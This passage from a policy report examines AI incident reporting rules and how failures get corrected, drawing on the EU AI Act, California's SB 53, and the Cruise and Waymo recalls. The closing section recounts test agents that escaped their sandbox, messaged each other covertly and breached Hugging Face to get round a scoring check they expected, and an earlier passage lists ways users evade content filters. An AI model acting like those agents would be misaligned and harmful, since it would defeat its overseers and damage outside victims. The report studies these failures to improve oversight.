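Each report must cover the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the model's role, the root cause and any corrective action. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and other developers a clear way to report them. These duties matter because the provider of a general-purpose model often can't see what happens inside a customer's product. A company also can't gather all this evidence after the incident. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission reasons that early signs of an incident are scattered and easily lost or overwritten before the provider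 learns of it.

### When the European duties begin

The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. It is less clear when the duty for high-risk systems applies, because of a July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment delays only the three sections of the AI Act that define high-risk systems, set the requirements for them and list the obligations of providers and deployers. The delay lasts until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into products.

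Article 72, on monitoring after release, and Article 73, on reporting, are in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, so both have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But they bind only providers of high-risk systems, and the rule that determines which systems are high-risk does not apply yet. The most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until that rule applies.

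*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, takes the other view, that both articles became applicable in August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. That is hard to reconcile with another part of the amendment, under which high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed sections take effect are subject to the Act only if their design changes significantly after that date. A system on sale today would therefore be outside Article 73 for now, even if the article is in force.

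This exemption can last much longer than the delay. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the high-risk rules. A company could sell its first copy of a hiring system in November 2027 and thousands more in 2028. As long as the design stayed the same, it would never have to report a serious incident under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, calls the provision "a loophole" in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*.

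The provision also gives providers a reason to avoid major improvements, since the whole Act would apply to a system after a significant redesign. How much this matters depends on what regulators consider significant. Many AI products change so often that they will probably lose the exemption soon, but a simple scoring model can stay the same for years.

Providers also lack the final guidance that the Act required the Commission to publish by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November. The final version had still not been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress after the amendment came out in July 2026. Several countries had not yet appointed the authorities that are supposed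 to receive the reports.

The draft does not cover general-purpose models (European Commission, 2025). Providers of these models have had a separate reporting template since 4 November 2025. Guidance on planning post-release monitoring is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. Its template will be voluntary because the amendment removed the Commission's power to impose a binding one.

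### Whether near misses should count

The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results. The OECD's definition of an AI incident lists similar harms, but most of them do not have to be serious, and the list also includes breaches of labour and intellectual property rights. Under both definitions, the harm must have happened, but the AI system may have contributed to it indirectly.

California's definition is narrower in one way and broader in another. As Sidhu and colleagues set out, a critical safety incident under SB 53 is one of four things:

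- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer in order to undermine controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and thereby shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

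The fourth category does not require anyone to have been harmed, but its threshold is high because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York adopted the same definition after dropping an earlier version that tied safety incidents to 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

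These definitions leave out many failures that engineers would want to study. For example, an agent may break into a company and steal data without injuring anyone. GovAI reports that California officials said the intrusion at Hugging Face fell below the state's threshold, though OpenAI did notify EU authorities.

Reports of near misses would reveal dangerous failures sooner. Suppose one in fifty escapes by AI agents from a test environment causes serious harm, and five developers have ten escapes each. A rule that covers only actual harm would produce one report on average, with a 36% chance of none. A rule that includes near misses would produce fifty reports, enough to show whether agents keep escaping through the same weakness. As with minor crashes of driverless cars, these reports help only if the near misses share causes with the serious harm.

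A developer may use its newest model internally, on its own code, for months before selling it, and an agent can attack an outside company during that time. SB 53 requires a report to state whether the incident was associated with internal use, so its drafters clearly anticipated such cases, but its thresholds for harm still apply. The European code covers a model's entire lifecycle but also focuses on harm. The case for including internal use seems strong, because it makes no difference to the victim whether the agent was already on sale.

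Near misses are harder to define. Sidhu and colleagues ask where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and whether repeated failures count as one incident or many. A broad definition could also produce far too many reports. In the earlier example, the filter caught 95 of a chatbot's 100 harmful conversations a day. If each blocked conversation counted as a near miss, the provider would have to file about 35,000 reports a year on cases where the filter worked.

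A better rule might require companies to report any failure of a safeguard that their own assurance case relied on. They would then have to report an agent that got out of its test environment, but not a blocked conversation. Companies could avoid the duty by writing vague assurance cases, so regulators would have to list some safeguards themselves, such as network isolation and monitoring.

US medical device law already requires manufacturers to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would probably cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. Companies must judge which malfunctions qualify, and they sometimes judge in their own favour, but this has been the law for decades. The NHTSA order also covers crashes in which nobody was injured, although operators no longer have to report minor ones with damage of $1,000 or less.

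### Lessons from nine other industries

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems by their goal, who reports and to whom, what kinds of incident they cover and whether an incident must have caused harm to be covered. They also looked at whether reporting is compulsory, who learns the reporter's identity and what happens after a report.

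Wei and Heim's most important finding is that few reporting systems try both to help people learn from failures and to hold someone responsible for them, because the threat of penalties discourages candour. They suggest that governments may need separate systems, such as a confidential channel for industry staff and a public channel for complaints that lead to audits.

Aviation separates voluntary reporting from compulsory reporting. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and removes identifying details before it shares the reports. The FAA also has at least eight voluntary programmes of its own, for groups such as pilots, dispatchers, technicians and flight attendants. Accidents go through a separate compulsory system. A similar arrangement for AI would let an engineer report a weak test environment to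 a body other than the one that fines the company.

Several sources also give a fuller picture than one. An estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that others had submitted. In an emergency department, healthcare staff identified the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers reported some that staff had not.

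Pesticides may be the closest parallel to AI because the harm can occur far from the manufacturer. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all supply information about it. With a chatbot, the user, the user's doctor, the chatbot's provider and the company that builds a product on it may each know part of what happened. If the law required only the provider to report, anything the provider never learned about would go unreported.

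Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established reporting systems, so their study is useful for designing one but provides little evidence of how many accidents reporting prevents. Airlines also had decades to agree on what counts as a near miss. It is easy to recognize when two aircraft pass too close to each other, but there is no comparable agreed standard for AI agents. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses in AI.

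### GovAI's proposals and the objections to them

GovAI's September 2026 brief notes that the public learned about that year's break-ins from researchers, AI companies, the victims and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations. Governments should extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. They should require independent investigations of the more serious cases and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source, specify which data developers must preserve, and try out safe harbours that reward early and candid reports. Developers should have to plan how they will fix a failure, and someone should check that they do so and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

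The last recommendation seems especially valuable. According to GovAI, the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn from incidents. If one company discovers that agents can escape through a common software tool, a competitor using the same tool may have to discover this for itself.

Companies can fairly object that they already face several reporting duties. If a model helps disrupt a power grid in Europe and people die as a result, its developer might have to report in Brussels within two days and in California and New York under other deadlines, with different definitions each time. The usual remedy is a shared form. The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 fields, seven of them compulsory, and the European Commission says it wants to align with it wherever possible. A shared form would let a company describe an incident once, but it would not settle which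 events the company has to report.

Too many reports are also a problem for the regulator. The FDA receives more than two million device reports a year, far too many for its staff to investigate one by one. It lets manufacturers combine many minor malfunctions into quarterly summaries. The FDA ended an older summary scheme in 2019 after journalists revealed how many reports the scheme had kept out of the public database. AI regulators could require an individual report for each severe near miss and published totals for the rest.

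Incident reports may contain trade secrets or explain how to repeat an attack. California exempts them from its public records law for this reason and will publish only anonymized summaries. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may often be able to guess which one a summary describes, and a summary vague enough to prevent that would help engineers little. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the cause after the company has fixed the weakness, as security researchers usually do with software flaws.

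The most serious objection to reporting is that a report could help someone sue the company. According to act legal, the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. That gives a company some protection, but a victim's lawyer may still be able to use the facts in the report. A safe harbour could offer more protection, but it should cover only prompt and complete reports. The promise of leniency will also give companies little reason to report if nobody punishes those that fail to.

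The arguments for requiring developers to report severe near misses are stronger than the arguments against. The main US state laws apply to only a few large developers, which can handle the paperwork, and reports required only after harm occurs come late for systems that can act in many places at once. Details of less serious near misses should probably be reported voluntarily and in confidence, at least until regulators have enough examples to write a clear definition.

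### When the reporting company controls the facts

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and showed them a video of the crash, but didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that the staff had intended to rely on the video to show what happened. Internet connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing all of the video clearly. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

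California's motor vehicle department learned about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video. On 24 October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The financial penalties took much longer:

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000, with an admission that Cruise had filed a false report |

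The penalties total about $2.1 million, while Cruise lost more than $2 billion in 2023. Losing its permits did much more damage. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars across the United States, its chief executive resigned, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. A reporting law therefore works better when the authority that receives the reports can suspend the service or alert another authority that can.

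Even so, Cruise's omission was relatively easy to discover, because a woman had been injured, emergency workers had come to the scene, and the car had recorded a video. When an AI agent breaks into a computer system, the victim may not notice, and the company that runs the agent may have the only complete record.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in the magazine Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

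If OpenAI knew about the breach in June, a 15-day limit would have required a report by mid-July at the latest. But no rule in the table would have required the company to inform the Australian government, because the reports go to authorities in the United States and the EU. Australia's data breach law requires the organization that holds the data to report a breach, so it doesn't produce a report if that organization hasn't noticed the breach.

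A duty to tell the victim would fill this gap. The deadline should be short, since the victim may need to change passwords or warn patients, and the duty should not depend on how much harm the developer believes it has done. OpenAI could see what its agent had accessed, but the Australian government could better judge how sensitive the data were.

For incidents without an obvious victim, regulators need ways to check what companies report. They could require companies to preserve the raw logs, then compare a sample of those logs with the reports. They could also take information from staff, customers and outside researchers. If an outsider reveals an incident that a company should have reported, the penalty should be high enough that staying silent isn't worth the risk.

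### Why incident databases don't give rates

Public databases collect incidents whether or not the companies involved report them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone and covers alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system is implicated. AIAAIC, a similar database, covers sudden events that have become public and could cause harm. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches news reports. Such databases can record harms that no reporting law covers, such as those from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice.

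But an incident usually has to attract a journalist or a volunteer before it gets an entry. The number of entries therefore depends on three things:

entries = amount of use × harms per use × share that someone records.

Suppose people use a chatbot 100 million times in one year, and 10 uses per million cause harm. If 2% of these 1,000 harms reach the database, it gains 20 entries. The next year, people use the chatbot 400 million times, but only 5 uses per million cause harm. If the news covers twice the share of these 2,000 harms, so that 4% reach the database, it gains 80 entries. The number of new entries has quadrupled even though the rate of harm per use has halved.

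Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Journalists write more about ChatGPT than about the software that a small town uses to check benefit claims, and a harm reported in English is more likely to appear in a database than one reported in a language its volunteers don't read. The AI Incident Database also encourages submissions with a leaderboard, and one enthusiastic contributor could raise a month's count even if nothing else had changed.

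Entries also vary in scope. The database's single entry for the sepsis model covers a tool that hundreds of hospitals used, while a fatal car crash may have an entry to itself. Classifying the causes doesn't solve this. The AI Incident Database offers several classification schemes because reasonable people classify the same incident differently, but according to Sidhu and colleagues, none covers all its entries. A chart of the most common failures may therefore partly reflect which entries people have classified.

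Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents the databases miss. If one database has 100 incidents of some kind, another has 80, and 40 appear in both, then the second database has captured 40% of the first one's cases. If that share also holds for all other incidents, the true total is about

80/0.4 = 200,

and the two databases together have missed about 60. But this assumes that they find incidents independently, and both rely on many of the same newspapers. An incident that one of them misses is likely to be missing from the other as well, so the true total is probably higher.

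Wei and Heim also point out that public databases often lack the information engineers need to learn from a failure. A news article may establish that a chatbot encouraged someone to stop taking their medicine, but rarely gives the model version, the full conversation or the safeguards that failed. These databases are best for finding kinds of harm that a company or regulator hadn't thought to look for.

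Compulsory reporting would improve the count of incidents, but calculating a rate also requires a measure of use, like the mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. AI providers could publish the number of conversations, or the number of tasks that agents carried out with access to email, payments or production databases. Those figures would reveal nothing about individual users, and providers already have most of them for billing.

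## Correcting failures so that they do not return

After a failure is reported, someone still has to contain it, find its contributing causes, choose and test a corrective action, release it in stages, and check in operation that it worked. The last step is the easiest to skip because by then people want to be finished, but the fix may not have worked. Waymo's vehicles, for example, kept passing stopped school buses after the company had finished installing its fix.

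### Containing the failure

Operators can contain a failure by restricting the system, rolling it back to an earlier version or withdrawing it altogether.

Waymo twice responded to failures in 2026 by restricting where or when its cars could drive. When it found that they might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits and updated their maps while engineers worked on a permanent fix. All affected vehicles had this interim update by 20 April, according to NHTSA. Waymo's cars also entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways and that Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. A restriction only works if the system can tell where it applies,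 which is easy for a freeway but much harder for a flooded road.

Rolling back to an earlier version quickly solves the problem when a new version caused it, as with OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But it removes every improvement made since the earlier version, including security patches, and it doesn't help if something else caused the problem. Returning to an earlier Claude model would not have fixed the 2025 routing fault, which was in the servers.

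Withdrawing the faulty system is the last resort, and it can do harm if the fallback is worse. Before taking any measure, the operator should save the logs and the faulty version, or investigators may have nothing to rerun. The operator should also test whether the containment works, because it can fail, as OpenAI's mitigation did in July 2026.

### Why a learned model is hard to repair

In ordinary software, an engineer can change a faulty line and read the code to see what else depends on it. A neural network has no such line, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights, most of which affect many different answers. Retraining the network on examples of a failure therefore changes weights that its other behaviour relies on.

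A model's total error count can fall even when retraining introduces new errors. Suppose a model gets 500 of 10,000 test cases wrong, and the retrained version gets 450 wrong. Retraining may have corrected 50 cases and introduced no new errors, or corrected 250 and introduced 200. Developers have to compare the two versions case by case to find out, and then look at whom the new errors affect.

A filter avoids retraining, but it tends to block only the form of the failure that its developers have seen. If a chatbot has explained how to make a poison and its developers add a filter for the poison's name, a user can get around it by describing the chemical, switching languages or spreading the request over several messages. Filters are harder to get around when they check the system's actions instead of the wording. In the invoice fraud, a rule that compares account numbers with the ones on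 file stops the payment however the thief phrases the hidden instruction.

Developers should test a corrective action on the original failure, variants of it and a broad set of unrelated tasks. They should also keep some of the variants out of the retraining data. Otherwise a model that has only learned the retraining examples will pass.

### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals end. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of why its cars did not. The software already had features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. This changed the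 effect of the existing features, so the software sometimes treated a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

Waymo's own monitoring picked up what the company calls the first known event on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus while children were getting off. A news report of the case prompted the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the regulator thought there had very likely been other cases.

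The school district in Austin, Texas, has cameras on all 519 of its buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports that the district found 20 violations by Waymo vehicles on video since the start of the school year in August. Districts without such cameras could easily have missed similar violations.

Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in these events. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a fix outside the usual schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known event.

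School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that on 20 November the Austin district complained of five violations since Waymo's 5 November letter about the fix. Some may have involved cars that did not have the update yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo refused. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped operating at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

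Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and does not require taking the vehicles to a garage. The remedy in this one was the November update, with no new repair, so the update and the recall were the same attempt, although safety engineer Philip Koopman counts them as two failed attempts.

The violations continued, and Austin had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal accident investigator, describes one on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.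 Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November update stopped the software from prioritising other vehicles' progress over staying still, but it could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman doubts the official cause for another reason. In many of the videos, he writes, the car neither stops nor visibly slows, so it can't have stopped and then proceeded. Austin's transport director also said that some cars did not stop at all. Both observations suggest that there were several contributing causes and that Waymo's update addressed one of them.

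On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had found came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is still open. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

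### Should Waymo have kept its cars away from school buses?

Koopman argues that Waymo should have, because it had evidence that its cars could not handle stopped school buses. He thinks it should have treated such buses as outside the conditions the cars were built for until it could prove otherwise. Waymo pointed to its general record, including 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers have. If its passengers had switched to ordinary cars for eight hours a day, some of them might have been less safe.

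The general record does not settle the matter, because it contains little information about behaviour near buses. Koopman compares 24 violations by about 200 Waymo cars in Austin, or 12 per 100 cars, with a rate of roughly 1% among human drivers. This overstates the difference, because each Waymo car drove about 1,000 miles a week by NHTSA's figures, roughly four times as much as a typical private car. Per mile, Waymo's rate would be closer to three times the human rate than twelve. That is still a poor result for a company that says it wants to do better than human drivers around school buses.

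A narrower restriction would probably have been the best choice. Koopman notes that districts publish their bus stops with estimated times, and that Austin has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Waymo could have routed its cars around those stops, or programmed them to treat every stopped school bus as loading. That would have caused some detours and delays, but Waymo could have kept its morning and afternoon service running.

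### Giving the fix its own threshold

A fix is a new claim about the system, so it needs its own threshold and observation period. Suppose a car wrongly passed a stopped bus once per 10,000 encounters before the fix. By the rule of three from the mileage calculations, the company needs

3 × 10,000 = 30,000

encounters without a failure before it can reject the old rate at 95% confidence. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000.

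Waymo has said that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week, according to Education Week (2026). If 3,000 of those encounters each week involve a stopped bus with its signals on, reaching 30,000 such encounters would take ten school weeks. Allowing for the holidays, a fix completed on 17 November could not have passed a test requiring that many encounters before about mid-February.

Even then, the company would know only that the fix had done something.

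| True effect of the fix | Chance of 30,000 encounters without a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Halves the failure rate | 22% |
| Cuts it by 90% | 74% |
| Cuts it by 99% | 97% |

A fix that only halves the failure rate has a fair chance of passing, and a good one can fail through bad luck. To show that the rate has fallen by 90%, the company needs 300,000 encounters without a failure, or about 100 school weeks. It should therefore also set an action threshold for the meantime. Two or more failures in 30,000 encounters would have a 4% chance of occurring if the fix cut the rate by 90%, and an 80% chance if it did nothing. Two failures would therefore be a sensible point at which to keep the cars away from buses.

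Tests before release can't replace this period. In early December, Austin lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. If each car met a bus every two minutes, there were 240 encounters, enough to rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 80. The empty lot also had little of the traffic that had led the software to classify the car as blocking traffic. The district reports two or three more violations after the session.

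Staged release has a similar limit. It protects the public from a fix that causes a frequent new problem, because only a few vehicles have the fix at first. But if 5% of the fleet has the fix, those vehicles meet 150 stopped buses a week and would need 200 school weeks, or more than five years, to reach 30,000. Companies should use the early stages to look for new harm, and expect to prove later that the old failure is gone.

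The observation period should be measured in relevant encounters rather than months. Waymo's eight months without a citation include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, so some violations may have gone uncited. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo how often each vehicle had met a stopped school bus, which is needed to calculate an incident rate. Outsiders can't calculate that rate because NHTSA has kept its total count of incidents confidential.

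### Approving updates in advance

In the US, a medical device manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This would make frequent retraining impractical. Since December 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another review.

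Under the FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices, a plan has three parts. The first describes the planned modifications specifically enough for reviewers to assess them. The second is a protocol that covers the data, the retraining method, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and how updates will reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each modification, how the modifications affect one another, and how the protocol controls the risks.

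For a sepsis model, a plan might allow yearly retraining on data from recent patients, using the same inputs. The protocol could require at least 80% sensitivity both above and below the age of 75, tested on patients whose data the developers never used for training. If the new version reaches only 79% in the older group, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. It also cannot lower the criterion afterwards, because departing from the protocol generally requires a new review.

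The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. Extending the model from adults to children, or letting it order antibiotics, would normally need a new review. Changing the definition of sepsis, as Epic did in 2022, would probably also be too large a change for the plan.

This is the closest any of these rules comes to continuous assurance, because it fixes the test before anyone knows the result. However, the manufacturer runs the tests itself, and the FDA doesn't check each update before release. The plan also covers only changes that someone foresaw. Nobody would have written a plan in advance for cars that think they are blocking a school bus. (A change that merely returns a device to its cleared specification usually needs no new review, but the manufacturer first has to know what went wrong.)

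Chatbot providers often replace a whole model within months, and no comparable US rule requires them to submit a plan first. The new model may have been trained on different data with a different method, so corrections to the old one may not carry over. Providers can turn every past failure and its variants into permanent tests for later models. A business that built its product on the old model must also repeat its own tests, perhaps on a date the provider chose.

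Chatbots have an advantage in volume. If a failure occurs once per 10 million conversations and the chatbot has 10 million a day, the provider can collect 30 million clean conversations in three days. But that assumes the provider recognizes every failure. If its monitor detects only half of them, the provider needs 60 million conversations without an alarm, and if the monitor can't detect the failure at all, no number of conversations is enough. A car company with cameras can easily recognize its failures, but it needs months of driving to measure how often they occur.

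### How aviation passes lessons on

In 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early after an ambiguous clearance and narrowly missed high ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The confidential reporting system that NASA runs for pilots grew out of that crash.

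The NTSB investigates accidents independently and can recommend changes to airlines, manufacturers and regulators, but it can't order them. Its recommendations have force because it tracks them in public. The Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each one addressed to it, and the NTSB keeps a recommendation open until it has judged the response. If an aircraft type has an unsafe condition, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which binds everyone who operates that type.

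Self-driving cars already have some of this. The NTSB is investigating the Austin violations, with both Waymo and the school district as parties, and intends to issue recommendations. Waymo's recall report is public, so a competitor can check whether its own software has a similar rule about priority vehicles. But the recall binds only Waymo, and other companies don't have to tell a regulator whether their cars share the weakness.

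Chatbots and agents have no standing investigator with a legal right to the records, and no public list of recommendations that stay open until someone acts. Companies have mostly not contributed to the independent incident databases. Wei and Heim found that most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. They contrast this with a US database of dam failures, which draws on federal programmes, professional bodies and dam engineers. Eight of the nine industries they studied have reporting systems beyond independent databases.

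The operators of an incident database also can't require a company to answer questions. The AI Incident Database lists the school bus case, but NHTSA could give Waymo until 20 January 2026 to answer its questions and fine it up to $27,874 a day for each violation if it did not.

### Does collecting incidents prevent repeats?

The evidence for incident reporting is weaker than its popularity suggests. The most encouraging case is aviation. In the late 1990s, US airlines, manufacturers and the government set out to cut the risk of dying in a commercial air accident by 80% within ten years, using accident and incident data to choose safety measures. They later reported a reduction of 83%. But aircraft and training were improving anyway, and there was no comparable group of airlines without the data. The programme also chose specific measures and checked that airlines adopted them, so it is better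 evidence for the whole process than for collecting data alone.

Reporting has also been common in hospitals for decades. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey reviewed 43 studies in 2015 and found some evidence that reporting improves how hospitals work, but little that it improves outcomes for patients. Collecting reports takes much less work than acting on them, and a hospital can easily collect them without acting on them.

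Violations in Austin fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year before the district put cameras on its buses to a little over 7,000, which suggests that the cameras deter drivers, provided that the district counted violations in the same way both times. The low rate of repeat violations is weaker evidence. A district police official said that about 98% of drivers who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second, but if only about 1% of all drivers receive one, most ticketed drivers would avoid a second by chance even if the ticket did not change how they drove.

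Waymo's record shows that collecting information does little by itself to stop failures from recurring. The company had its cars' sensor data, its own monitoring and the district's complaints, yet violations continued for months. In June 2026 it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). That autumn, its cars entered closed freeway lanes. These incidents may have had a different cause, but the June recall evidently did not keep the cars out of closed roads.

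The most defensible claim is that collecting incident reports helps when someone must act on them and then check the result. Testing this for AI would require knowing what proportion of new incidents repeat a known cause, and whether that proportion falls after companies share a fix. Nobody can calculate this yet, partly because there is no agreed way to count a recurring failure, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

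## One incident from first signal to repair: the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, so the incident is evidence of how well a leading laboratory detected and handled a failure, not of how a released product behaves. It is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a technical report with a timestamped list of events and let outside researchers study the agents' transcripts.

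The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software weaknesses it is given. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that normally block such work. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and many of those 198 are probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had not given them internet access or a way to contact each other, but they all installed software from the same package server. They found ways to leave messages on it and to reach the internet through it.

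### From the first messages to the disclosure

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left each other messages on the package server during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team noticed both around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
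| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it went down | OpenAI found the administrator-level compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Found a new route to the internet and started a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Compromised Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI asked whether its own data were affected |
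| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI received an alert and began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | The two companies matched their evidence, and OpenAI disclosed its role |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

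The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify cheats. They attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about that scorer. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without the attack.

### How long detection took

The time to detection depends on which failure one counts from.

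| Failure | Began (UTC) | Someone responsible knew | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents messaging each other | 12 May, 17:06 | About 26 May | About 14 days |
| Administrator access to the package server | 26 June, 20:15 | 5 July, 19:50 | 9 days |
| Renewed internet access | 8 July, 00:06 | 19 July, 12:03, at the earliest | At least 11.5 days |
| Compromise of Hugging Face | 11 July, 04:38 | 20 July | About 9 days |

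Hugging Face was much faster. It detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, as KQED reported, about two days after the agents first got data out of its systems. Finding out who was behind it took another week, including four days after the public disclosure.

OpenAI's figure of nine days was also partly luck. The alert on 19 July was for a second intrusion, into OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Agents running a different internal model had found material that the earlier agents left behind and used it to get in. OpenAI discovered the first intrusion while investigating the second, and might otherwise have taken much longer to find it.

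The response to that alert was also slow, given how fast the agents work. Staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By then, the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that raised the alert.

### A warning that nobody escalated

On 27 June, responders traced the alert to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server to pass messages and as a way into the wider network. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test had gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

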